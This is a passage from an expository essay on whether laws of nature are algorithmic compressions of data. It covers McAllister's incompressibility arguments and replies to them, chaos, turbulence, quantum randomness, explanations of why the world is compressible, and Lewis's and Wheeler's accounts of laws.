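The last test compares data with a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. According to McAllister, many data sets from astrophysics, meteorology, finance and polymer science are indistinguishable from one. He concedes that this is the weakest of the tests, and Wheeler points out that the digits of π, which are highly compressible, pass it too. Even a true random walk gives a compressible list of positions. After ten thousand steps of one unit to the left or right, a walker is typically about a hundred units from the start, so each position takes about eight bits to write. A list of the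 steps contains the same information and takes only one bit per entry.

McAllister's argument from information adopts the convention that the information in a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. If a law compressed the data about some phenomenon, he says, scientists would gain no information by collecting more, but they plainly do. Wheeler replies that scientists can never be sure they have the best compression, and that "information" has other senses. In Claude Shannon's sense, for example, a message is more informative the less probable it was. In any case, the argument works only against complete compression. For the coin that lands heads four times in five, knowing the bias saves 278 bits in 1,000 tosses, yet each new toss still provides about 0.72 bits of information on average.

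### Disturbances and residuals

Wheeler considers the argument from local causes the most serious. McAllister distinguishes the phenomenon a scientist wants to study from perturbations, meaning everything else that affects a reading. In physics, typical perturbations are dirt, friction, vibration, impurities, stray magnetic fields and the habits of the person who reads the dial. These differ from one occasion to the next, so no rule covers them all.

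This is a good reason to expect that residuals will never shrink to nothing and that part of them will resist compression. The whole record may still be compressible, because the residuals can be much shorter than the record. Carnegie Mellon's *36-462 Lecture 8*, a set of slides on randomness, states that the most compressed description of anything is itself incompressible. If we could shorten it appreciably, we would have an even shorter description of the original data. Every data set therefore has an incompressible core, however good the law, and McAllister has to show that this core is about as long as the data.

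Twardy, Gardner and Dowe answered McAllister in 2005 with examples of compression by minimum message length (MML). In a passage that Wheeler quotes, they say that dozens if not hundreds of papers had applied MML to real data, on subjects including protein structure, psychiatry, wildfires and the behaviour of lost people. They write, "Each such paper is a specific counterexample to McAllister's conjecture." Since the conjecture is about empirical data sets in general, one good counterexample is enough to refute it.

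McAllister (2005) replies in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, which Wheeler also quotes, that MML still lists every data point. It replaces each reading with its distance from a curve, so the new list has as many entries as the old one. If the data set is infinite, so is the list of distances, and the message is no shorter. He calls this "enumerative compression" and holds that it differs in kind from algorithmic compression.

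Wheeler responds that the universe may contain only a finite amount of data, and cites a 2003 study of the microwave background that favoured a finite universe. This makes the defence depend on an open question in cosmology. A better answer uses a measure that Chibbaro and Vulpiani describe, the complexity of the first N symbols of a sequence divided by N, as N grows without limit. For binary sequences it is 0 if a fixed rule generates the sequence and 1 if there is no regularity. For the biased coin it is about 0.72. Barrett and Huttegger (2019), in *Quantum Randomness and Underdetermination*, describe an infinite sequence that is only partly regular. It consists of a thousand ones, a thousand zeros and a thousand random digits, then three more such blocks, and so on forever. No finite program prints all of it, but one can shorten any long stretch to about a third of its length. McAllister's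 standard would not count this as a saving, because the shortened sequence is still infinite.

Calling the method "enumerative" does not help either, because Kolmogorov complexity counts the bits of a list the same way it counts the bits of a formula. Wheeler adds that hardly any algorithm can reproduce data without some unstructured input, such as physical constants and initial conditions.

The strict thesis also has consequences that few scientists could accept. Schatz (2015), in *The Randomness of Empirical Data, the Simplicity of Hypotheses, and Extreme Priors*, considers an endless stream of data that is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense. No description of its first l digits can be shorter than l − b, where b is constant for the whole stream. As the data accumulate, the fraction of their length that any law could save approaches zero, which Schatz says would make scientific explanation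 "wholly ineffective".

Schatz also concludes that anyone who knew that all data were random could reject certain hypotheses without making an observation. One example is the hypothesis that every second digit is 0, which a single observation could refute and which a fair coin would obey forever with probability zero. It is a theorem that no Martin-Löf random stream satisfies any hypothesis with these two properties. Schatz takes this as a reason to look for a weaker notion of randomness or a different treatment of probability.

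McAllister has since accepted, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), that a formula plus a bit-by-bit record of the discrepancies is typically shorter than a plain transcription of the data, provided the pattern accounts for much of the variation. He now denies that this shows the pattern is real. He argues that the same cause can produce the same pattern in two experiments, while other causes add so much noise to one of them that a different pattern gives the shorter description of its data.

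Data that one project treats as noise may also contain further patterns, as McAllister (2009) shows in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* with measurements of microwave radiation from the whole sky. Most of the signal is a uniform background at about 2.7 kelvin. The Earth's motion adds a variation of about 0.0034 kelvin, and there are also fluctuations of less than 0.0001 kelvin, some of which cosmologists attribute to the uneven matter from which galaxies formed. Each pattern shortens the description of what the previous one left over. The uniform background fixes a reading to about one part in 800, which saves nearly ten bits, and accounting for the Earth's motion saves five or six more.

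The argument from local causes therefore holds, but only as an argument about residuals. The other three arguments do not establish even that. Chibbaro and Vulpiani broadly accept the conclusion of McAllister's 2003 paper in this weaker form, that a law compresses a regularity in the data, not all the data. They add that separating the regularity from the noise requires a suitable choice of scale, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

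### Short laws and long starting values

Disturbances are not the only source of incompressible data. Chibbaro and Vulpiani show that a simple law can produce them with no disturbance and no element of chance. Start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat:

x → 2x mod 1.

In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right. Each step also drops the digit that crosses the point, so 0.110100… becomes 0.10100… and then 0.0100…. The law takes one line, but someone who knows only the first 20 digits of the starting value cannot predict the value after 20 steps. Every further step requires one more bit. Equivalently, any error in the starting value doubles at each step, which makes the map chaotic.

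Some starting values give regular sequences. One third is 0.010101… in binary, and the map sends it to two thirds and back forever. But Martin-Löf proved that almost all numbers between 0 and 1 have incompressible digits, so a number picked at random almost certainly gives an irregular sequence. Davies had written that chaotic systems are not algorithmically compressible. Hosni and Vulpiani (2020), in *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models*, call this misleading, because the law of a chaotic system is compressible. The sequence it generates is generally incompressible because the starting value is incompressible.

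The law saves more when the observer records the sequence more finely. If an observer writes down ten binary digits at each of 1,000 steps, the plain list takes 10,000 bits. Successive entries share nine of their ten digits, so the law and a starting value of 1,009 digits can replace the list, a saving of almost nine tenths. If the observer notes only whether each number is below one half, the list takes 1,000 bits, and so does the starting value needed to reproduce it, so the law saves nothing. With either record, the description has to grow by one bit per step. For a pendulum, by contrast, an error in the starting position or speed causes a prediction error that grows roughly in proportion to time, so ten more bits in the starting values extend the prediction about a thousand times as far ahead.

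Three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity usually behave chaotically, so the same problem affects astronomy. Davies's six numbers per planet work well for a century, but predictions over longer times need more and more digits. Manin (2013), in *Kolmogorov Complexity as a Hidden Factor of Scientific Discourse*, notes that settling whether the solar system will last another 100 million years would require knowing the planets' masses, positions and speeds more precisely than is possible.

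Manin argues that basic scientific theories typically divide into laws of low Kolmogorov complexity and initial or boundary conditions whose complexity has no definite limit. Ptolemy's rule that planets travel on circles carried around by other circles is short, but the sizes of the circles and the speeds of motion had to come from observation. Newton's laws also need measured positions and velocities. The central formula of the Standard Model of particle physics is far longer than any formula taught in schools, yet Manin counts it among the highly compressed laws. He extends the division to biology, counting natural selection among the laws and actual populations among the data.

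Manin compares laws to programs and observations to their inputs, though he calls this "only a metaphor". The comparison helps explain why McAllister's search for exact compressions failed, since a law without its inputs does not reproduce any particular data set.

Even Mach's example, the refraction of light, needs such inputs. Suppose an experimenter sends 100 rays into a block of glass and records the angle α at which each arrives and the angle β at which it continues, using ten bits per angle. Snell's law, which Mach quoted, gives β from α and a single constant, so it can remove nearly half of the 2,000 bits if the errors are small. It gives no information about the α values, because the experimenter chose them. Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out that these values are compressible if the experimenter increased the angle by the same amount each time, and incompressible if the experimenter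 chose every angle at random. They accept the step from α to β as "a genuine form of compression" but do not find the example particularly deep. A defender of the claim about practice should therefore say that a law compresses observations given the conditions of the experiment.

### Turbulence

The flow of a liquid or gas is a harder test. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change, fit on one line. But the number of variables needed to describe the state of a turbulent flow grows roughly as R^(9/4), where R is the Reynolds number. This is the speed of the flow times its size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. Chibbaro and Vulpiani give typical values of R between a million and a billion for fully developed turbulence, which means between about 3 × 10¹³ and 2 × 10²⁰ variables.

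Nobody can measure a starting state of that size accurately, and small errors grow quickly because the equations are chaotic at high Reynolds numbers. So no computer, however powerful, can reproduce an individual turbulent flow for long. Chibbaro and Vulpiani conclude that we cannot say the equations compress turbulent behaviour.

Physicists nevertheless accept the equations for turbulence, which correctly predict velocities over short times and averages over long ones. The equations also give the right statistics, including how the fluctuations change with scale, and reproduce the large structures that form in the flow.

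A defender of compression can reply that averages and statistics are data too, and that the equations yield a great many of them from one line, which makes the equations a lossy compression of the flow. The reply is fair, but it means physicists must first decide which features of the flow to keep. Hosni and Vulpiani give an example from weather forecasting. The equations that Lewis Fry Richardson proposed for the atmosphere were correct but too detailed, because they also described fast waves irrelevant to the weather. John von Neumann and Jule Charney recognised that forecasters needed equations without those waves.

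It is also doubtful that anyone could have found such laws by compressing records. Chibbaro and Vulpiani imagine a forecaster with no theory, who looks for a past state that closely resembles the present one and predicts that what followed it will happen again. The number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant variables. Even for deterministic systems, the most favourable case, they estimate that fair accuracy requires 10¹² observations with six variables and 10¹⁶ with eight. A short law may therefore exist for a record that is much too small to reveal it. The Navier–Stokes equations came instead from Newton's mechanics, the assumption that matter is continuous, and some thermodynamics. This counts against a strong version of the claim about practice, on which finding a law is nothing more than compressing the data at hand.

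### Irregularity from a short program

Wheeler's reply to the argument from local causes uses Rule 30, a simple program studied by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. It works on a row of cells, each of which is on or off. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both off, the cell next takes the previous state of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite state. When only one cell is on at the start, successive rows form a widening triangle. Small shapes recur throughout the triangle, but they vary in size and collide irregularly. Wheeler likens them to McAllister's phenomena, which recur in nature but with different disturbances each time. After 1,000 rows the triangle contains a million cells, but a program of a few hundred bits can generate it.

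Wheeler concludes that an observer inside such a world could collect data that are hard to compress, even though the world as a whole is highly compressible. But any piece of the triangle also has a short description, made up of the program and the piece's location. It takes only about 20 bits to pick out one cell among a million. A column of 1,000 cells may look random to someone who sees nothing else, and that person may never find the program, but the column's Kolmogorov complexity is low. In a world like this, McAllister's thesis would be false even for local data, although scientists might still fail to compress the data, which might also pass tests of randomness.

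Our world may not be like this. Wheeler says that the history of the universe ought to reduce to a very simple set of algorithms, but Rule 30 gives such a short description only because its first row is simple. If coin tosses had set the first row, a description of the pattern would have to include their results. It would still be much shorter than the pattern, since about 2,000 cells in the first row determine a million cells below it. But it would no longer be a few hundred bits long, and most of it would be initial conditions, as in Manin's division.

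### Quantum outcomes

On the standard account of quantum mechanics, some data are unpredictable even for someone who knows the laws and the complete initial state. For example, if a physicist prepares an electron's spin to point in one direction and measures it along another, at an angle θ to the first, the result is "up" with probability cos²(θ/2) and "down" otherwise. This formula can replace a long table of the frequencies at different angles, but it generally cannot replace the list of individual results. At about 53 degrees, the probability of "up" is 0.8, and 1,000 results take about 722 bits to record, as with the biased coin. At 90 degrees, the two results are equally likely, and the formula does not shorten the list at all.

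Wheeler accepts that if this account is right, the basic laws will be probabilistic, and expects any compression they provide to be lossy. That concedes too much, because the code for the results at 53 degrees is lossless. But no code based on these probabilities can shorten the results at 90 degrees.

Wheeler's other suggestion is that hidden variables determine the results. He discusses the physicist Gerard 't Hooft's proposal that the universe is fundamentally a vast grid of cells that follow deterministic rules, much like Rule 30. According to Wheeler, a theorem by John Bell requires such theories either to allow influences faster than light or to hold that the experimenters' choices are themselves fully determined. He considers either option compatible with the view that laws are compressions.

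But determinism alone would not make the results compressible. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions and move deterministically, yet Barrett and Huttegger point out that, given the right sort of initial arrangement, we should still expect random results. The incompressible digits would then be in the starting state, as they are in the doubling map.

Experiments can provide evidence about the probabilities. Suppose a physicist records an endless series of measurements at 90 degrees as zeros and ones. A clear excess of ones or a persistent pattern such as 010101… would count against the standard theory. But Barrett and Huttegger prove that no computable procedure can tell whether the full sequence is Martin-Löf random. Any procedure that outputs "random" must do so after reading finitely many digits, perhaps a million. If every later digit were zero, a finite program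 could print the whole sequence, yet the procedure would still output "random".

They also describe sequences that meet a slightly weaker standard of randomness but are not Martin-Löf random. A truly random process would produce one of these with probability zero, but an observer limited to computable methods could never get evidence that the results were not such a sequence. Physicists can therefore have good evidence for the probabilities in quantum theory, and can report that nobody has found a shorter description of the results than those probabilities allow, but they cannot establish by experiment that none exists.

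## Why would the world be compressible at all?

Fewer than one possible table in 2^999 has a description 1,000 bits shorter than itself, yet physicists have found laws that let them shorten tables of real observations by far more than that. This is puzzling only if all possible tables were equally likely, as they would be if fair coin tosses had determined the digits. An explanation of why the world is compressible has to identify what is wrong with that assumption.

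### Compressibility and the usefulness of mathematics

Barrow (1991) uses compressibility to explain why mathematics can describe nature. On this account, mathematics works because it is the most convenient language people have found for writing down compressions. In the public lecture, Barrow defines mathematics as the collection of all possible patterns, so any world with a pattern in it must be mathematical. Davies likewise treats "the world is algorithmically compressible" as a way of saying that regularities exist.

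Barrow's answer explains only part of what puzzled the physicist Eugene Wigner. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, Wigner (1960) points out that Newton could check the law of gravitation only to about 4%, but that it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. The law fixed fewer than five binary digits of a measured quantity in Newton's day and about twenty by Wigner's, though the formula was no longer. Barrow's answer explains the first five digits, since some formula will summarize rough data that have a pattern, but not why the same formula should also fit fifteen further digits that nobody had yet measured. Barrow comes close to conceding this in the lecture, where he says it remains a mystery that such simple mathematics applies so widely.

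Chibbaro and Vulpiani call the claim that the world is comprehensible because it is compressible "a truism", equivalent to saying that laws of nature exist. This seems right as a reply to anyone who asks why there are laws, because Barrow calls the compressions laws, so compressibility cannot also be the reason for them. But the two statements are not quite equivalent, since a long record of a biased coin is compressible and few people would call the bias a law of nature. Barrow also leads up to the claim with a list of physical features that make the world intelligible, and Chibbaro and Vulpiani give a shorter list of what they call "lucky facts". These lists offer more substantive explanations of why the world is compressible.

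### Local and uniform rules

One of the lucky facts is locality, meaning that distant events have little effect on what happens here and now. A ring of 1,000 cells, each on or off and all updated together once a second, shows how much locality can shorten a description. If a cell's next state could depend in any way on the whole ring, the rule for that one cell would be a table with 2^1000 entries. If it depends only on the cell and its two neighbours, the table has eight entries and takes eight bits. Separate tables for all the cells would take 8,000 bits, but if every cell uses the same table, eight bits are enough for the whole ring. Rule 30, for example, is local and uniform in this sense.

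The main equations of physics have both properties. Chibbaro and Vulpiani note that Newton's, Maxwell's and Schrödinger's equations are differential equations, which relate changes at a point to conditions right around it. Gravity reaches across any distance, but Barrow points out that it weakens fast enough for nearby sources to dominate. The step from 8,000 bits to eight corresponds to what Wigner calls invariance. Two rocks dropped together from the same height land together everywhere, not just in Pisa, and do so now as they did in Galileo's time. Wigner thinks physics would be impossible without such regularities.

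Barrow adds that all electrons are identical and that energy comes in fixed packets. If an electron could circle a proton at any distance, as Newton's mechanics allows, every hydrogen atom would have its own size and its own chemistry. Balmer's formula needs only one constant because hydrogen atoms are all alike. Barrow also lists linearity, which means the effect of two causes together is the sum of their separate effects. A linear law with ten inputs needs ten coefficients, whereas an arbitrary table for ten inputs with ten settings each has ten billion entries. The physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark make a similar argument about machine learning in an abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Machine Learning and the Simplicity of the World*. They argue that symmetry and locality help explain why neural networks can approximate the functions of practical interest with exponentially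 fewer parameters than arbitrary functions would need.

None of this is guaranteed. Quantum mechanics violates locality in the sense of Bell's theorem, and a short equation for an isolated system can fail because the system's surroundings affect it. Chibbaro and Vulpiani's example is arsine, a pyramid-shaped molecule. The quantum equation for an isolated arsine molecule describes it as spread over two mirror-image shapes, but experiments find it in one of them because it interacts with the many particles around it. Explaining short laws by locality and uniformity also leaves open why the rules are local and uniform. The explanation is still some progress, because physicists can test for locality and uniformity separately and can describe a world without them.

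### Why microscopic details drop out

The other lucky fact is the separation of scales. A grain of pollen in water receives an enormous number of molecular impacts every second, yet physicists describe its motion with one line, the Langevin equation. For a grain held by a weak spring it is

d²x/dt² + γ dx/dt = −ω²x + cη,

where x is the grain's position, ω depends on the spring, γ is the friction, and η is random noise of strength c. Two numbers, γ and c, stand in for all the molecules. This works because the molecules move so much faster than the grain that their separate histories leave no trace in its motion beyond a steady drag and a patternless jitter.

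*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of compression. One replaces a detailed state with a coarser one, as when a few fields of velocity and temperature replace the positions of all the molecules in a fluid. In the other, most parameters of the microscopic rules turn out not to matter. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, worked out how the second kind comes about.

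Their simplest model has particles on a line of sites. At each step a particle stays put or hops one, two or three sites to either side, and seven parameters give the probabilities. To find out how well observations can reveal the parameters θ, they used the Fisher information matrix,

g_μν = −Σ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν,

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. The eigenvalues of this matrix rank combinations of parameters. A large eigenvalue belongs to a "stiff" combination, which a few observations pin down, and a small one to a "sloppy" combination, which hardly affects what anyone observes.

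All seven parameters are equally easy to measure after one step, but after many steps only three combinations matter much: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. These are the three terms of the standard diffusion equation. The other differences fade. For example, suppose one rule gives all seven moves a probability of 1/7, while another forbids hops of two sites and gives the other five moves a probability of 1/5. Both have no drift and the same variance, four squared sites per step. After one step, a dozen particles would usually be enough to tell the rules apart. After a hundred steps, both rules produce almost exactly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and telling them apart would take something like ten million particles.

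Machta and colleagues found much the same in a model of a magnet with thirteen parameters. As they restricted their observations to fewer and fewer sites, only two combinations of parameters stayed important, and these correspond to the temperature and the external magnetic field. There is a similar hierarchy in models from systems biology and other fields where nobody can derive the large-scale theory step by step. In several of these models the eigenvalues range over a factor of ten billion, so inferring the sloppiest combination in that range would take ten billion times as much data as inferring the stiffest.

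This is the best-developed explanation of why theories of large things can be short. Many worlds with different microscopic details would look alike from far enough away, and one short theory fits them all. But the calculation assumes some uniformity, because it starts from a microscopic rule that is the same at every site and step. The hierarchy also depends on what people choose to observe. Machta and colleagues say that we should not expect a hierarchy in experiments that measure one parameter at a time.

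### Simple outputs from random inputs

Another proposal is that the coin-tossing assumption is wrong. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with M keys. The probability that it types a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M^1000. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the string 010101… by typing a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, which has probability 1/M^21. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, use this idea to explain why random mutations so often produce symmetrical structures.

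Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, extended the idea from computers to natural processes that turn inputs into outputs. Someone who knows the process can run it on every possible input, count how often each output x appears, and give the commonest outputs the shortest code words, of about −log₂ P(x) bits. An output that one input in a thousand produces then has a description of about eleven bits, plus the description of the process itself. If the process is simple, a common output must therefore be simple too. Put the other way round,

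P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c is small for a simple process. Since nobody can compute K(x), Dingle and colleagues replaced it with an estimate from a compression method and allowed two adjustable constants.

One test of the bound used RNA molecules 55 units long, which fold into shapes. There are about 10³³ possible sequences and about 10¹³ shapes, but half of all sequences fold into fewer than one in a thousand of those shapes. The probability of a shape fell as its complexity rose, roughly as the bound predicts. A model of the daily biological clock, a model of financial trading and a scheme for drawing plants gave similar results.

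The evidence from evolution is suggestive but less direct. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of tiles that stick together, as proteins do, and rewarded all sixteen-tile shapes equally, so selection could not favour one over another. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, the 17 most symmetrical still made up about 30% of the outcomes. Among 34,287 real protein complexes, the most common are also simple and symmetrical, but selection may have played a part there, and Johnston and colleagues attribute some of the close numerical agreement with their model to chance.

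The bound only sets an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) describe two RNA shapes of equal complexity. One is about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer shape needs bonds that RNA does not easily form. Complex outputs may also be more common in total than simple ones, because there are so many more of them.

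The most telling result in the 2018 paper for the puzzle about laws comes from a process that Dingle and colleagues built from a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, each chosen at random to be 1 or −1. The process strongly favoured some outputs, but not the simple ones. When they built grids by repeating a single row, shifted by one place each time, a preference for simple outputs appeared only if that row was very simple. So the argument explains why a world with simple laws contains many simple things, but not why the laws are simple. A random process might have generated the laws too, but that process would also have to be simple. It is also not known how far the argument extends, because Dingle and colleagues leave open how many of the patterns that scientists study come from simple processes of this kind.

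### Could observers exist in any other world?

Barrow argues in the lecture that we should not be surprised to find patterns, because without any order there would be nothing for natural selection to act on and no one to be surprised. The 1991 book gives some examples of how life depends on order. In a space of four dimensions, even simple waves would not travel at a single speed, so signals that left at different times would arrive together, and brains depend on signals. Without fixed packets of energy, there would be no stable atoms of a definite kind to build a body from. A brain is also a compressor, and it is useful to an animal only if the animal's past experience bears on its future.

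The observer argument explains why we find ourselves among some regularities. An animal needs reliable chemistry and a fairly steady supply of food and warmth, but it does not need gravity to follow Newton's formula to one part in a million, or hydrogen in distant galaxies to emit the same lines as hydrogen on Earth. If life requires order in its own neighbourhood and everything beyond is left to chance, the next 1,000 bits of observation from outside would have a one in 2^1000 chance of continuing the familiar pattern. On the observer argument alone, astronomers should have found disorder as soon as they looked beyond the region where life needs order.

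A defender can reply that a law with no boundary is simpler than one that stops at the edge of the solar system. That is true, but it helps only if simpler worlds are more probable to begin with. The explanation then rests on this assumption, and the observers add little to it. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, explicitly postulates that the chances of what an observer sees next follow Solomonoff's method of prediction, which favours continuations that short programs can produce. From this Müller derives an orderly external world and a solution to the problem of Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers who arise by a chance fluctuation in a disordered universe. The theory is ambitious, but it assumes compressibility from the start.

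### Discovery, presupposition or selection

Barrow writes that science is "predicated upon the belief" that the universe is compressible. People do have to look for a pattern before they know that there is one, but believing in a pattern does not shorten a record of observations, and many searches fail. A failed search does not refute the belief, because nobody can prove that a large record is incompressible. A successful search shows that one particular record is compressible, and the belief about the whole universe goes well beyond all such discoveries combined.

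It is harder to settle to what extent scientists find compressible records because they look for them. Wigner says that it takes skill to find phenomena that depend on only a few conditions, and that Galileo's most important step was to restrict himself to fairly heavy bodies. The most spectacular predictions in physics concern machines, which people build so that they know every relevant condition. A student once asked whether physicists who studied the phenomena we disregard might have arrived at a quite different theory that explained just as much. Wigner admitted that there is no definite evidence against this possibility.

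Durham (2020), in *Why is the universe comprehensible?*, argues that the choice of a question already limits the possible answers. An apparatus that measures an electron's spin along one axis can only give "up" or "down" along that axis. But this limits only the form of the answers. When electrons are prepared with spin at 90 degrees to that axis, each result is still "up" or "down", but no one has found a rule that links the results.

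Barrow suggests that the brain would compress the universe, whether or not it was compressible, by leaving things out. Leaving things out shortens a record, but what remains need not have a pattern. Every tenth toss of a fair coin, for example, is as unpredictable as the full sequence. But the share of heads in a million tosses will almost always lie between 49.8% and 50.2%, so people who record only averages will find stable regularities even where single events follow no rule. Some of the order in science probably arises this way.

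Physicists may have chosen to study planets and falling bodies because these were tractable, but that choice does not explain the accuracy of Newton's law of gravitation. They made it when their measurements were good to a few per cent, so they could not have selected for the law's agreement with the next fifteen binary digits, which had not yet been measured.

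## Are laws of nature just the shortest description of what happens?

David Lewis held that laws of nature don't make anything happen, so he would not explain the lasting accuracy of Newton's law of gravitation by saying that the law makes bodies move as they do. *Humean Supervenience in the Light of Contemporary Science* (Karakostas, 2009) quotes his description of the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact", with no necessary connections between one fact and another. Philosophers call this view Humean, after David Hume. For Lewis, laws are like the symmetry of a picture made of dots. The symmetry is real, but the picture contains only dots and gaps.

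### Lewis's balance of simplicity and strength

To separate laws from other true generalisations, Lewis considers every deductive system whose theorems are all true. A system with no axioms is perfectly simple but gives no information, while one that lists every event in history as an axiom gives full information but is not simple at all. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength, which is how much information it gives about the world. In Lewis's 1994 version, a regularity is a law if and only if it is a theorem of that system. Other philosophers count only the axioms as laws.

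The account gives a plausible way to tell laws from coincidences. Presumably no lump of gold or uranium is a mile across. A lump of uranium that size would explode, so the fact about uranium follows from nuclear physics, which also covers a great deal else. The fact about gold would need its own axiom, which would add very little strength.

Lewis's account leaves open how much strength an extra axiom must add to justify the loss of simplicity. Sider, in *Accept no substitutes*, calls the account schematic until someone supplies particular measures of strength, simplicity and balance. Lewis hoped that, given how nature is, one system would come out far ahead of all the others. He also said little about what simplicity is. *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws* (Wheeler 2016) points out that Lewis sometimes seems to equate it with the number and length of the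 axioms.

These two can conflict. Bielińska (2026), in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with*, scientific practice, gives the example of Gauss's law, which relates the electric field E to the density of charge ρ. Physicists can write it in either of two ways:

∂Ex/∂x + ∂Ey/∂y + ∂Ez/∂z = 4πρ

∇·E = 4πρ

The second form is shorter, but it requires a definition of the divergence, ∇·. Bielińska argues that counting axioms would favour the long form, although physicists regard the two as the same law. Counting total length gives a clearer answer. Each use of the short form saves 17 symbols and the definition takes about 24, so the short form gives a smaller total once it is used twice. Maxwell's equations use the divergence twice, once for the electric field and once for the magnetic field.

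### One quantity instead of two

Wheeler defines a law as an algorithm in the best compression of nature's data, where total length alone determines which compression is best. Because the compression is lossless, it cannot give up strength for a shorter description. The description has to list whatever the algorithms leave open, which makes it longer. A candidate law that takes 100 bits to state belongs in the best compression if it shortens the rest by 101 bits, but not if it saves only 99.

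Wheeler's laws are also rules, whereas Lewis's are true statements. Wheeler (2017), in *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics*, illustrates this with a sequence that starts from a single 0. At each round, replace every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Five rounds give

01101001100101101001011001101001,

and twenty rounds give more than a million digits. The two replacement rules correspond to laws. The starting 0 corresponds to initial conditions and physical constants, which Wheeler counts as data and not as laws, however many there are.

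Lewis's mosaic consists of qualities at points and the distances between those points. Karakostas objects that quantum mechanics does not fit this picture, because the joint state of two entangled particles does not follow from their separate states. Physicists can prepare two electrons whose spins are always opposite when measured along the same axis, although each electron alone is equally likely to give "up" or "down". Wheeler's definition avoids this difficulty because it requires only data, and data can describe pairs as well as points. Wheeler adds that people who believe in necessary connections can accept the definition too, though it will appeal more to those who want to do without them.

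This neutrality depends on what counts as data. Wheeler includes all possible recordings in the history of the universe. If these included recordings of events that never happened, the definition would already rely on facts about what could have happened, and Humeans want laws to help explain those facts. A safer reading is that the data cover all actual events, whether or not anyone records them.

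### Pendulums and lossy laws

Many of the equations that physicists call laws are not exactly true of anything. The law of the pendulum gives the time T of one full swing as

T = 2π√(l/g),

where l is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula treats the bob as a point and the pivot as frictionless, and it ignores the width of the swing. For a pendulum one metre long, it gives 2.006 seconds. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to either side, it really takes about 2.021 seconds, even without friction.

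Lewis's systems contain only truths, so they exclude this formula. In 2001 the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell proposed allowing some inaccuracy in return for a large gain in simplicity, as lossy compression does. Wheeler adopts the idea but thinks it suits algorithms better than axioms, because computers use programs to compress data. When software shrinks a photograph to a twentieth of its size, the result contains visible blocks that were not in the scene. Wheeler likens these to the point masses and frictionless pivots of physics.

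Wheeler also distinguishes such laws from rules of thumb like "aspirin relieves headaches". The pendulum formula is never exactly right, but physicists know what it leaves out and can add corrections one at a time. Nobody can do this for the aspirin rule, which is sometimes exactly right, because nobody can list all the conditions under which it fails.

Bielińska objects that lossy laws come with no criterion for how much error to allow. Newton's second law implies that a force of one newton accelerates a one-kilogram body at 1 m/s², but it is unclear whether a measured acceleration of 1.02 m/s², or even 1.2 m/s², would still count in favour of the law. Wheeler answers that the tolerable error depends on the use and the circumstances. The ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules, is good enough for a gas at the surface of the Sun, but a cold gas in deep space needs van der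 Waals's longer equation. Wheeler admits that some readers will think this comes too close to making laws depend on human interests.

A two-part description doesn't need a threshold, because it records the errors as residuals. A body that accelerates at 1.2 m/s² takes more bits to record than one that accelerates at 1.02. We can use the same method to decide when to correct the pendulum formula. At 20 degrees the formula is off by one part in 130, so it predicts about seven bits of each reading. Multiplying by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the angle of swing in radians, reduces the error to about one part in 19,000, so the corrected formula predicts about fourteen. The correction takes eleven characters, or 88 bits, so it shortens the total description once there are thirteen sufficiently precise readings, provided the angles are already recorded.

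This makes the description lossless again, but it weakens the pendulum formula's status as a law. A complete description of the universe would probably not contain the formula, because more general laws of mechanics would already cover pendulums. Wheeler accepts something like this in the 2019 paper, where the laws of nature are the algorithms of a lossless compression and lossy laws serve the practical aims of scientists.

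### Can a summary explain what it summarizes?

Suppose a physicist cites the law of gravitation to explain why a dropped ball fell 4.9 metres in its first second. If the law is a summary of what all bodies do, including this ball, the fall seems to be part of its own explanation. Humeans usually reply that the events explain the law in one sense, by making it true, and the law explains each event in another, by connecting it with others. Critics answer that this is still circular, since the fall helps make true the law that is supposed to explain it.

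The compression view has a good reply for a single fall. If we deleted this ball from the data, the shortest description of everything else would almost certainly contain the same law, so the law does not depend on this fall. The reply does not extend to all falls together, because a summary cannot explain why there is a pattern to summarize. Someone who wants to explain the pattern could add Armstrong's relations of necessity, which Wheeler's definition permits. But then those relations, not the algorithm, would explain the pattern, and they would have a better claim to be called laws. A Humean has to hold, like philosophers who identify explanation with unification, that fitting events into a pattern is explanation enough.

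Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, raise a related objection about experiments. In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted found that a compass needle lying parallel to a wire turns when a current flows. Others had placed the needle at right angles to the wire and seen nothing. Experimenters often create arrangements that have never existed to find out whether a law still holds there. Dewar and Weatherall argue that this makes no sense if laws are summaries, because a good summary of events in one region gives no reason to expect anything about a new arrangement.

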